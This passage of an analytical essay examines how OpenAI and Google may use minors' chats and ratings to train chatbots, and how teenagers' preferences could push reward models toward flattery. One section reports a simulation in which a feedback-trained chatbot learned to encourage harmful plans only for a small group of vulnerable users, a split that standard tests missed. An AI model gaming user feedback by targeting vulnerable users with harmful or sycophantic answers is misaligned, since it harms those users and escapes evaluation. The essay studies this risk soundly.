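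Younger children could be in the data too. OpenAI shows users only two age categories, under 18 and 18 or over, so a 12-year-old who enters a false birth date could end up in ChatGPT for Teens, under the same training default as a 15-year-old. In its European policy, OpenAI says it does not knowingly collect data from children under 13 and will investigate reports and delete the data where appropriate. The policy doesn't cover models already trained on that data.

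Age prediction uses signals linked to an account, so it appears not to cover a teenager who uses ChatGPT without signing in. She can turn training off, but OpenAI saves that choice only in the browser where she made it, so she has to opt out again if she switches from her laptop to her phone.

Chats on school-managed accounts may come under a different rule. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats in ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions. OpenAI might therefore be free to train on the girl's question about her quarrel if she types it into her own account, but not into a school workspace.

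### Gemini

Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both chat history and training. When it is on, Google saves chats to the user's account and may use them to train its models. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. A teenager who wants to keep her chat history must therefore also allow training. In ChatGPT, she could turn off training and keep her history, provided no parent managed the setting.

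Google's explanation of Keep Activity doesn't state whether the setting is on or off by default for adults or teenagers. Its Gemini privacy notice mentions age, for example in limiting the import of calling and texting history to adults, but has no separate training rule for users aged 13 to 17. An auditor could check the default with a test account.

Children under 13, or under a higher age in some countries, do not have the Keep Activity setting. A parent uses Google's Family Link app to decide whether the child may use Gemini. The same rules presumably apply to the child's chats as to chats with Keep Activity off, although Google does not say so explicitly. Google's general privacy policy covers people who use Gemini without signing in. Google does not associate their data with an account, so it would have no account birth date to show which of them are minors.

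Keep Activity also covers chats that people import from other AI services. If Google lets teenagers use this feature, a teenager could import ChatGPT conversations that a parent had kept out of OpenAI's training, and Google could then train on them. Google does not use recordings of spoken chats to improve its services by default, but it treats the transcripts like any other chat.

No Gemini setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Yet Google says it won't use future chats to improve its AI models if Keep Activity is off and the user sends no feedback. The anonymised data may therefore serve other purposes, but Google doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

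### Ratings that override an opt-out

Ratings are the easiest route into training to overlook, because an opt-out from training does not cover conversations that the user rates. OpenAI's European policy has the same exception, allowing the company to use content if training is on or if the user gives feedback.

For preference training, this exception can cancel most of the effect of opting out. Suppose a teenager has 100 conversations in a month and rates an answer in three of them. Turning training off keeps out the 97 she didn't rate. But a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have used those 97 anyway, and it can still use the three she rated. The opt-out still has some effect, because OpenAI could otherwise have used the unrated chats as prompts for annotators or as examples to imitate.

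The exception is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI tells parents. When it introduced parental controls, it said that parents could opt out of training so that their teenager's conversations "won't be used to improve models powering ChatGPT". But its rule on ratings contains no exemption for linked teenagers or anyone else under 18. If the 15-year-old's mother has opted out and the girl gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, the general rule would allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation about the quarrel. OpenAI does not say whether the mother's choice or the girl's rating takes priority. It says only that it may use rated conversations, so it could be discarding those from minors without saying so.

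Google's exception can cover more conversations than OpenAI's, but only from the last 24 hours, and it includes any files or material from connected apps in those chats. If the girl asked Gemini about a rash in the morning and about her friend in the evening, feedback on the evening's answer could give Google both. OpenAI's exception covers only the conversation she rated, but includes the whole conversation, which could go back months.

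Specially trained teams at Google review Gemini feedback and the chats that come with it. Google may keep the reviewed material for three years. It disconnects this material from the user's account, so deleting Gemini activity would not remove it.

These rules matter even for young children, because Google tells parents of under-13s that they or their child can report inappropriate or incorrect content, and that the child can mark the response as bad. The advice does not mention the 24 hours of chats or the three years. If the ordinary rule applies, a nine-year-old who reports a frightening answer also gives Google 24 hours of chats.

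Discarding such a report could make it harder for Google to find failures in its filters. A company could use the report to improve safety classifiers without treating the child's rating as evidence of what a good answer looks like. Google lists making Gemini safer as one example of how it uses feedback, but it also reserves the right to use feedback to develop its products and machine-learning technologies in general.

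OpenAI gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as examples of feedback, which leaves unclear whether choosing between two answers shown side by side also counts. Both companies say they do not train on temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, but neither explains whether rating an answer in one changes that.

Implicit signals, such as returning the next day, are harder to trace than ratings. OpenAI's training setting covers conversations, and the opt-out in its European policy covers only content. That policy separately lists usage data, including the features people use and the actions they take, among the data OpenAI uses to improve its services. This does not show that OpenAI trains models on teenagers' behaviour, but a parent who turns training off cannot assume that OpenAI ignores the teenager's return visits when it compares two versions of a model.

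### When a user turns 18

OpenAI is gradually starting to move users automatically from the teen version of ChatGPT to the adult one. According to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, users receive a notice about a week before the change and a reminder around the date. Any link to a parent ends, and users gain full control of their account settings.

Other settings stay as they were, so if training was on at 17, it stays on at 18 unless the user turns it off. If a parent had turned it off, it presumably stays off until the user changes it. The 18th birthday would be a natural time to ask the user whether to allow training, because they can now decide without a parent. But the "Review settings" link in OpenAI's email opens the safety settings, while the training setting is under data controls.

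OpenAI doesn't say what happens to chats from before the user's 18th birthday, which remain in the account unless the user deletes them. If a parent kept training off for three years and the user turns it on at 18, it's unclear whether the earlier chats can then be used for training. OpenAI says that existing conversations may keep their previous settings after a change to parental controls, which would exclude the teenage chats. But it also says that the training setting continues to apply to chats the user has archived, which could mean that the current setting governs old chats too.

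A company that wants to exclude minors' data therefore has to go by the user's age at the time of each chat or rating. If it checks only whether the account belongs to an adult today, it will include everything the user wrote or rated at 15. A conversation that a user began at 17 and continued after turning 18 would need its own rule.

The company also has to record that age before it separates the data from the account. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. Separation protects users' privacy but makes one person's chats hard to find again. Without an age label added beforehand, the company may be unable to tell which of the remaining chats and ratings came from minors.

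## Estimating how much minors' ratings count

A company that has labeled its data by age can calculate minors' share of its users, messages and ratings. It can also try to estimate how much minors' ratings influence the reward model. These figures can differ widely. One teenager may chat every evening without ever rating an answer. Another may rate every answer but have little influence on the reward model because her ratings match what it already predicts.

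Influence matters most for the decision and is the hardest of the four to measure. A practical definition is how much the reward model's scores would change if the company retrained the model without minors' ratings. Where minors and adults prefer the same answers, the scores would hardly change, however many ratings minors had given. Public data covers minors' share of users fairly well, their share of messages poorly, and their share of ratings barely at all.

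### Minors' share of users

The most useful American survey is Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), which covered 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. ChatGPT was their most popular chatbot, used by 59%, compared with 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI. Pew surveyed adults in February 2026 and published the results in *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) and, by age group, in *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

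Two sources include younger children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers ages 8 to 17.

| Group | Any use | Regular use | Source |
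|---|---|---|---|
| US, 9 to 12 | Nearly half have used a chatbot or companion | 26% at least weekly | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 13 to 17 | 77% have used AI in their free time | 47% at least weekly | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 13 to 17 | 64% use chatbots | About 30% daily | Pew Research Center |
| US, 18 to 29 | Not given | 31% daily | Pew Research Center |
| US, 30 to 49 | Not given | 34% daily | Pew Research Center |
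| US, all adults | 49% use chatbots | 24% daily | Pew Research Center |
| UK, 8 to 17 | 56% use AI | Not given | Ofcom |

The 77% and 64% figures for American teenagers come from surveys that asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Pew's figures for teenagers and adults are easier to compare, although it surveyed the teenagers some months earlier. Teenagers are about as likely as adults under 50 to use a chatbot every day, and much more likely than older adults.

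These rates allow a rough estimate of minors' share of American users. The United States has about 22 million people aged 13 to 17 and about 267 million adults. At Pew's rates, about 14 million of those teenagers and 131 million of the adults use chatbots, so teenagers are just under 10% of these users. The same calculation for daily users gives about 9%. Including children under 13 would raise both figures. The estimate covers all chatbots together, and a single product could have a much younger or older audience.

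A company's own count may be less reliable than a survey, because it depends on the ages that users enter or the company infers. SiliconANGLE (2025) put under-18s at about 10% of the 20 million users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. That figure cannot include many of the minors who signed up with an adult's birth date. Survey evidence suggests that false ages are common across chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although the most popular ones require users to be at least 13. Some of these children may have used Gemini with a parent's permission rather than lying about their age.

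Asking parents would not correct the count either. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, reports that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of parents said their teenager did.

### Minors' share of messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT use, classified a representative sample of conversations by topic and traced the product's growth to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the study excludes under-18s, people who were not signed in, and business and education accounts. The study can't be used to calculate minors' share of messages, because the total omits their messages too.

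The study does show that a count of users can be a very misleading guide to an age group's share of messages. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, though the underlying figure, about 46%, covers only people who had stated their age, and they may not be typical. Even so, it would be hard to guess so large a share from Pew's survey, in which Americans aged 18 to 29 were slightly less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to use a chatbot every day. Young adults must be writing far more messages per person, unless the difference arises because the ChatGPT figure is worldwide and Pew's covers only the United States.

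Sixteen-year-olds might write as much to AI models as 19-year-olds do, but parental controls and school rules limit some of them, and their use probably rises and falls with the school year. Among those who had used AI on the day before the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey, children and teenagers both spent about an hour with it. Time spent is only a partial guide to how much they write, because an hour might contain five long homework explanations or a hundred short messages to an AI companion.

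If minors make up 10% of users, they would have to send three times as many messages per person as adults to account for 25% of all messages. Given how much young adults write, that is conceivable for a chatbot popular with teenagers, but no published figure supports it for ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Minors' share of ratings

No company appears to have published how often minors rate answers compared with adults. Some of the limited evidence on how minors use and feel about chatbots suggests they rate more often than adults, and some suggests they rate less often.

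One reason to expect more ratings from minors is that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in emotional and personal conversations, and some teenagers use chatbots for such conversations. McClain and colleagues found that 16% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Ofcom found that 11% of British 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. But many more of the American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information (57%) or for schoolwork (54%), and these uses may attract fewer hearts. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a figure of four in five teenagers, but this figure combines the two uses, so it doesn't show how common emotional use is.

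Minors also seem to enjoy AI less than their heavy use suggests. In a Youth AI Safety Institute survey, only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. People who treat a chatbot as a homework tool may see no reason to send it a heart, though they might still use the thumbs-down when it gets an answer wrong.

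#### An invented example

Without data, a company can at least calculate what different rating rates would mean. Let m be minors' share of messages, and let k be how often they rate a message compared with adults. If k is 2, minors rate twice as often. Then

minors' share of ratings = km / (km + 1 − m)

On a hypothetical chatbot, minors are 10% of users, write as much per person as adults, and are twice as likely to rate a message. Of every 100 messages, minors write 10 and adults write 90. If adults rate 1% of messages and minors rate 2%, minors give 0.2 ratings for every 0.9 from adults, or about 18% of all ratings. If minors instead write 25% of the messages, they give 40% of the ratings.

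| Minors' share of messages | Rate half as often | Rate equally often | Rate twice as often | Rate three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

The range from 5% to 50% is too wide to support a decision. A company can narrow it by counting messages and ratings for each age group on its own systems. Outside critics can't make those counts, so they should be careful about saying that minors' ratings are either negligible or dominant.

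#### Who rates in research datasets

Published preference datasets don't fill the gap, because their raters are adults or people of unknown age. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is among the best documented. It links ratings of live chatbot conversations to a survey of each rater. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but all were adults. A researcher can use it to compare 20-year-olds with 50-year-olds, but extending the trend to 14-year-olds would be guesswork.

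The annotators behind OpenAI's 2022 method were also adults, though mostly young ones. Of the 19 who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, almost three-quarters were under 35. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, took votes from visitors to a public website without recording their ages. Some may well have been minors, but nobody can identify their votes.

A developer that relies on paid annotators already trains without minors' judgments, even if it has no policy on them. The decision about minors' ratings matters when the developer adds feedback from its own users.

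### When minors' ratings change which answer wins

In a second invented example, which returns to the girl's quarrel, adults choose the flattering answer over the frank one 45% of the time and minors 65% of the time. The reward model has no data on raters' ages, so it learns from the combined figure. If minors give a share q of the ratings, raters choose the flattering answer 45% + 20% × q of the time.

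The Bradley–Terry formula turns that percentage into a difference in scores. The table also shows how often the ideal trained model would give the flattering answer, assuming that it began by giving each answer half the time and that β, the penalty for drifting from that starting point, is 0.25.

| Minors' share of ratings | Choices for the flattering answer | Its score minus the frank answer's | Flattery after training |
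|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −0.20 | 31% |
| 10% | 47% | −0.12 | 38% |
| 18% | 48.6% | −0.06 | 44% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 51% | +0.04 | 54% |
| 40% | 53% | +0.12 | 62% |

The combined ratings favor the flattering answer when minors give more than 25% of them. Below that share, the frank answer still scores higher, but at 10% minors' ratings already raise flattery from 31% to 38%. A company that only checked whether its reward model preferred the frank answer would miss this increase.

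The 25% threshold depends entirely on the invented preferences. If adults chose the flattering answer 48% of the time instead of 45%, minors could bring it to half of all choices with 12% of the ratings. If adults already chose it more than half the time, minors' ratings would strengthen an existing preference for flattery. If minors like flattery less than adults do, removing their ratings would make the model more flattering. Real evidence about adolescents' preferences therefore matters as much as the number of ratings they give.

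Minors' share of ratings can also vary widely between topics, which the overall share doesn't show. A reward model's score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so what it learns about quarrels between school friends comes mainly from ratings of similar conversations. Minors might give 10% of all ratings but 60% of the ratings on that topic. With the same invented preferences, people would then choose the flattering answer 57% of the time in school quarrels. Minors would have almost no influence on questions about mortgages. A company estimating how much minors' ratings count should therefore measure their share for each topic.

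### How training changes the weight of a rating

A company rarely trains on ratings in the same proportions in which it collects them. One reason is that companies may limit each user's contribution. Ouyang and colleagues capped the number of prompts from any one user, and a similar cap on ratings would reduce the influence of a small group of very active teenagers. Mixing in other data also dilutes every user's ratings. If user ratings are 20% of the comparisons that train a reward model, and minors give 18% of those ratings, minors supply 3.6% of the comparisons.

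Selection can work in the opposite direction. In the traffic that Han and colleagues drew on, about 0.1% of messages had a heart, or one for every 999 without. In their training set, 10% did, or one for every nine without. Relative to a message without a heart, each message with one therefore counted about 111 times (999/9) as much as it would have in a random sample.

This boost applies to everyone's hearts, so it does not favour minors over adults. It also should not change which answers score highest, because in a perfectly fitted classifier it adds the same amount, about 4.7, to the log-odds of a heart for every message.

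The number of hearts in the training set affects how likely the classifier is to learn a pattern found only in minors' hearts. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts. If minors gave 18% of them, as in the invented example, about 180 would come from minors. At the same share, a training set with 100,000 hearts would contain about 18,000 from minors. A model could easily miss the pattern with only 180 examples, but a large model has a much better chance of learning it from 18,000.

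A single heart partly reflects how readily the user gives hearts, so the classifier may also score an answer higher because of the user's habits. Suppose teenagers send more emojis and give more hearts. Chat models tend to copy the style of earlier messages, as Nie and colleagues found at Meta, so teenagers would also receive answers with more emojis. The classifier could then learn to predict more hearts for answers with emojis, even if the emojis didn't affect any teenager's rating.

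### What happens when a model combines groups

The two-answer example worked like a simple vote, but with more than two answers the result can be stranger. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when its data omit something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. It might be the rater's mood, the instructions the rater followed or, as here, the rater's age.

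They proved that a reward model trained by ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, so a real reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

For example, suppose there is a third possible answer to the girl's question, which only asks what she wrote to her friend. Adults give 60% of the ratings, and all of them rank the frank answer first, the flattering one second and the third answer last. Minors give the other 40%, and all of them rank the flattering answer first, the third answer second and the frank one last.

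| Answer | Chance of beating each of the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 40% against frank, 100% against the question | 70% |
| Frank | 60% against flattering, 60% against the question | 60% |
| Question | 40% against frank, 0% against flattering | 20% |

The flattering answer gets the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer the frank answer. Every rater prefers the flattering answer to the question, which raises its average. With these rankings, minors need only a little over a third of the ratings to make the flattering answer win. They would need more than half if raters compared only the frank and flattering answers. A company therefore can't assume that a group with a minority of the ratings will always be outvoted.

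Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the adults in this example claimed to prefer the question to the flattering answer, the frank answer would rank first. Someone giving a thumbs up or down after a chat is unlikely to think this way, but people in an organised campaign might.

#### Combining groups can also hurt minors

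In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on ratings from high school students. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most users find its answers slightly better, but the students who needed the information are much worse off.

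Comparisons cause this problem because they record which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Imagine that mentioning a school counsellor lowers each adult reader's satisfaction by one unit and raises each minor's by ten. If minors are 20% of readers, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 units. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that doesn't mention the counsellor, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when context is hidden.

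Removing minors' ratings may not always protect them, because a general model trained only on adults' ratings might serve teenagers worse where their needs differ from adults'. Keeping minors' ratings in the pool would not solve the problem either, since in this example they are included but outweighed. Paid annotators who know that the reader may be 15 could do better if their instructions ask them to consider how much each answer helps.

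Combining groups is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. Age would then be harmless, but it causes trouble when it makes people like particular kinds of answer more or less.

#### Finding the disagreement

A company without age labels can still look for signs that its raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices.

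They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one version of the method, the result was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined result showed that the method had detected the mixture without labels for the two kinds of ratings.

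The same approach could flag questions that divide a company's users, such as who was right in a quarrel. It would not show that age caused the division, because differences in culture, mood or income could produce the same spread. The company would still need age labels on at least some of the ratings to check.

### When the model can tell who is asking

In the argument so far, minors' preferences matter because the reward model mixes them with everyone else's, which assumes it can't tell the groups apart. But it can often make a good guess from clues such as a mention of Thursday's maths test or being grounded. It can then learn to reward one kind of answer for people who sound like teenagers and another for everyone else, instead of a compromise between the two.

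The simulation by Williams and colleagues produced this kind of split, with the chatbot encouraging harmful plans only for the small group of users who rewarded it for doing so. The researchers defined that group by vulnerability, not by age. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the users' backgrounds, which implied that most users were independent and made their own decisions, while those in the small group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

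The effect showed little sign of fading even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group. In one demonstration, the trained model gave opposite kinds of response to two users whose descriptions differed only in what they said about the user's character. This also happened when the groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

A group that gave 2% of the ratings had a large effect here because the chatbot could change its answers for those users alone, raising its total reward without lowering its ratings from anyone else. In a simple vote, a group that size could hardly influence the result.

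#### Why the average can hide it

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the split, probably because they contained few of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, although nobody had planted this one.

An average can hide the problem even when a test includes the affected users. For example, a model might flatter everyone 40% of the time before training, then flatter users who sound like minors 80% of the time and everyone else 38% of the time. If minors write 5% of the test conversations, the average is still about 40%. A company that looked only at the average would miss that flattery had doubled for minors.

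An estimate of minors' influence needs at least two numbers: how much their ratings change the model's answers to everyone, and how much they change its answers to people who write like minors. The first could be close to zero even if the second is large.

Mixing in safety training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also trained several Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, on exploitable feedback, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in those as well as in the small Llama model.

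#### How far this applies to minors

Targeting may be harder in real life than it was in the experiment. The experiment deliberately matched users' backgrounds to their feedback, so the clues reliably showed what each user would reward. Age is a less reliable clue, because many teenagers would reject an answer that encouraged something dangerous, and plenty of adults are vulnerable. Unlike Meta's and OpenAI's models, the chatbot also had no separate reward for helpfulness or safety to counteract the users' feedback.

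The researchers didn't test real people, partly because doing so could be unethical in these settings. Their results therefore can't show that any existing chatbot treats minors differently, but they undermine the argument that minors' ratings are safe to use simply because there are too few of them to matter. A company making that argument would also have to show that its model cannot recognise minors, or that it gives them equally good answers when it does.

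Paid annotators reduce this risk. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It could still learn to answer teenagers differently if annotators reward different answers to teenagers' questions. But those differences would reflect the annotators' judgment and the instructions they were given, rather than what pleased the teenagers in the moment.

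## Judging whether adolescents' ratings favour flattery or risk

The worked example in which minors' ratings tipped a model towards flattery used invented figures. It assumed that minors choose the flattering answer 65% of the time and adults 45%. Minors' ratings would make a real model more flattering or more reckless only if four things were true, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

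| Step in the claim | Evidence on flattery | Evidence on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minors judge answers differently from adults | Moderate, but only for a friend-like tone and ages 11 to 15 | Weak: it comes from gambling and driving games |
| The difference favours flattery or risk | Weak: a friendly tone is not unwarranted agreement | Weak: peers sometimes make adolescents more careful |
| The difference shows in ratings | Weak: adolescents chose between chatbots in a survey, not in an app | Very weak: the games involved no rating of answers |
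| The difference survives training | Plausible: some differences between groups of adults do | Plausible, for the same reason |

### A chatbot that talks like a friend

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) make the most direct comparison of adolescents and adults in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 in the United States. Everyone read two short chats, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot, which the researchers call relational, talks like a friend. It tells the student it is proud of them and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other, which they call transparent, points out that AI has no feelings and speaks in general terms about what helps groups work together. Both encourage the student to raise the problem with the group.

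| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Adolescents were also a little more likely than parents to want neither (27 adolescents compared with 16 parents).

The paper is inconsistent about what the parents were choosing. According to its research questions, parents picked a style for their child, but according to its description of the procedure, everyone picked the chatbot they would use in their own lives. The difference matters because a father might enjoy a chatbot that says it cares about him and still not want one for his 12-year-old. If parents chose for their children, the 13-point gap compares what adolescents like with what parents think is good for them, and is little evidence of how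 adults would rate answers to their own questions.

If the parents did choose for themselves, both groups prefer the relational style, adolescents more strongly. Among people who picked one chatbot over the other, 83% of adolescents and 65% of parents picked the relational one. If a model starts out using each style half the time, and β, which sets the penalty for drifting from that starting point, is 0.25, the ideal model trained on the parents' choices alone would use the relational style 92% of the time. If adolescents supplied 10% of the choices, the figure would be 94%. Leaving out the minors would hardly change the model's tone, because the adults' choices alone already make it mostly relational.

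#### Who likes it most

The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to be having a harder time. On scales where the average is 50 and most people fall between 40 and 60, they scored 46.6 for the quality of their family relationships, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. They scored higher for anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and for stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their peer relationships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms, which the parents reported, did not differ clearly.

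A one-time survey can't show whether unhappiness draws adolescents to this style or whether something else explains both. The link could still matter for training, because if anxious adolescents also talk to chatbots more and rate them more often, their preferences will be overrepresented in the data. Kim and colleagues did not measure rating habits, so this still needs to be checked.

#### Warmth, flattery and plain words

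The student in these chats has done nothing wrong, so neither chatbot has anything to correct. The study therefore measures adolescents' liking for warmth, and it can't show whether they would choose a flattering answer to the 15-year-old's quarrel over a frank one. An answer can be warm without flattering her, since it can still tell her that her last message was harsh.

The two chatbots also differ in ways that have little to do with friendship, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in warmth or sophistication may have affected the results. The relational chatbot uses plainer language, such as "I think sharing them could really help", while the transparent one says "Clearly explaining how being overlooked affected you could encourage the group". The transparent chatbot also cites research and reports what many students feel, which a 13-year-old who wanted to talk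 might hear as a lecture. Only the relational chatbot asks the student a question.

Some of what the adolescents liked may therefore be worth teaching to a general model. Plain words, less lecturing and a question before the advice would also serve many adults better. Asking a question first would counter the drop in follow-up questions that Meta saw when it trained on hearts. But each choice covers a whole answer, so it does not record whether the adolescent liked the short sentences or the promise to be there "anytime".

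The adolescents' ratings hint at a mixture of emotional appeal and helpfulness. On five-point scales, the relational chatbot scored 0.79 points higher for emotional closeness, 0.41 higher for helpfulness and 0.31 higher for trust. The researchers conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the helpfulness gap narrowly missed statistical significance. That conclusion looks shaky because the helpfulness gap was larger than the trust gap, which was significant.

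### Adults like agreement too

The best experiments on agreement, as opposed to warmth, are on adults. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either sided with them or disapproved of what they had done.

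People whose chatbot sided with them were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and they rated agreeing answers up to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one.

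These adults were in a quarrel like the girl's, and they gave higher ratings to the answer that made them less likely to apologise. A company that excluded every minor's ratings would still collect ratings like these from adults.

That comparison, though, offered only agreement or disapproval, and people may have disliked being told off more than they liked being told they were right. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 adults talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that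 it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Only a small majority of adults preferred the flatterer when a neutral alternative was available, so adolescents could like agreement much more or much less than adults do.

#### Waiting does not cure it

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it on topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and they felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

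After its April 2025 failure, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On this evidence, asking users about the chatbot three weeks later would still favour the sycophantic version, because the harm appeared in how people felt about their friends and families. The study included no minors. A 14-year-old who is still learning to repair friendships could plausibly be harmed more than an adult, which would be a reason to worry about what the model says to her but wouldn't show that her ratings are worse than an adult's.

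#### Does the liking for agreement change with age?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether participants' traits, including demographic ones, changed how strongly they preferred the agreeing chatbot, and found no significant effects. If people's liking for agreement fell steeply throughout life, the study might have found some sign of this among adults of different ages. The result is weak evidence against a large age effect, because the study could have missed a real difference and a trend among adults may not extend to 13-year-olds.

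One of their experiments also varied tone separately from agreement, with some answers sounding warm and human and others machine-like. Agreement affected how adults rated the answers' quality and whether they would return, but tone had no significant effect on either. The adolescents in *I am here for you*, by contrast, responded strongly to tone when the advice stayed the same.

The studies' designs differ too much to conclude that adolescents are swayed by warmth and adults by agreement. Each adult in the tone experiment read a single answer, while each adolescent read two chats and could compare them, which makes a difference in style easier to notice. The parents, who also saw both chats, liked the warm one too. In a better test, minors and adults would read the same four answers about a quarrel, combining a warm or neutral tone with flattering or frank content. This one experiment would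 cover the first two steps of the claim, and a company could run it with a few hundred consenting families.

### Teenagers who distrust praise

Some teenagers recognise flattery without help. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, analysed 11,083 posts about AI written on the Reddit forum r/teenagers between January 2023 and July 2026. One poster repeatedly went to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and felt praised and appreciated, but concluded that "it's just artificial connection" and that it was like talking to a mirror. Another followed a chatbot's advice on a date, then warned everyone else against it.

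Other posts point the opposite way. One teenager asked why a robot understood them better than their friends and family did, and another used a companion app because they had "no one else to talk to". Zhu reports that the odds of a post being mainly about AI companionship fell by about 13% a year, while posts about whether content is real became more common. But this only shows what people on the forum wanted to discuss, so attachment could have grown even as its share of posts fell. Nobody checked the posters' ages, and people who write about AI on Reddit are not typical of those who use it.

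*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports interviews with Chinese middle-school students, who used chatbots mainly for learning. Most trusted chatbots fairly highly, and one said that if he were unsure between two exam answers, he would believe the chatbot's. But students also found the answers "excessively compliant", and one objected that conflict is a crucial part of emotional experience. That student might well have preferred the frank answer about the quarrel.

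These accounts can't establish how common such scepticism is, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume everyone under 18 likes flattery. They also suggest that the same person may want different things from a chatbot on different subjects, trusting it too readily on homework and too little on friendship.

### Risk-taking in front of friends

The argument about risk starts from a large body of research on adolescent decisions, most of it older than chatbots. In a well-known experiment, Gardner and Steinberg (2005, *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*) divided 306 people into three groups, aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over. Each person answered two questionnaires about risk and played a driving game, either alone or with two others of the same age.

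Risk-taking fell with age, and people took more risks with peers than alone. They also paid more attention to the benefits of a risky choice than to its costs. Peers had a stronger effect on the two younger groups. In the driving game, their presence doubled risky behaviour among the adolescents, raised it by half among the 18- to 22-year-olds and made no difference among the adults.

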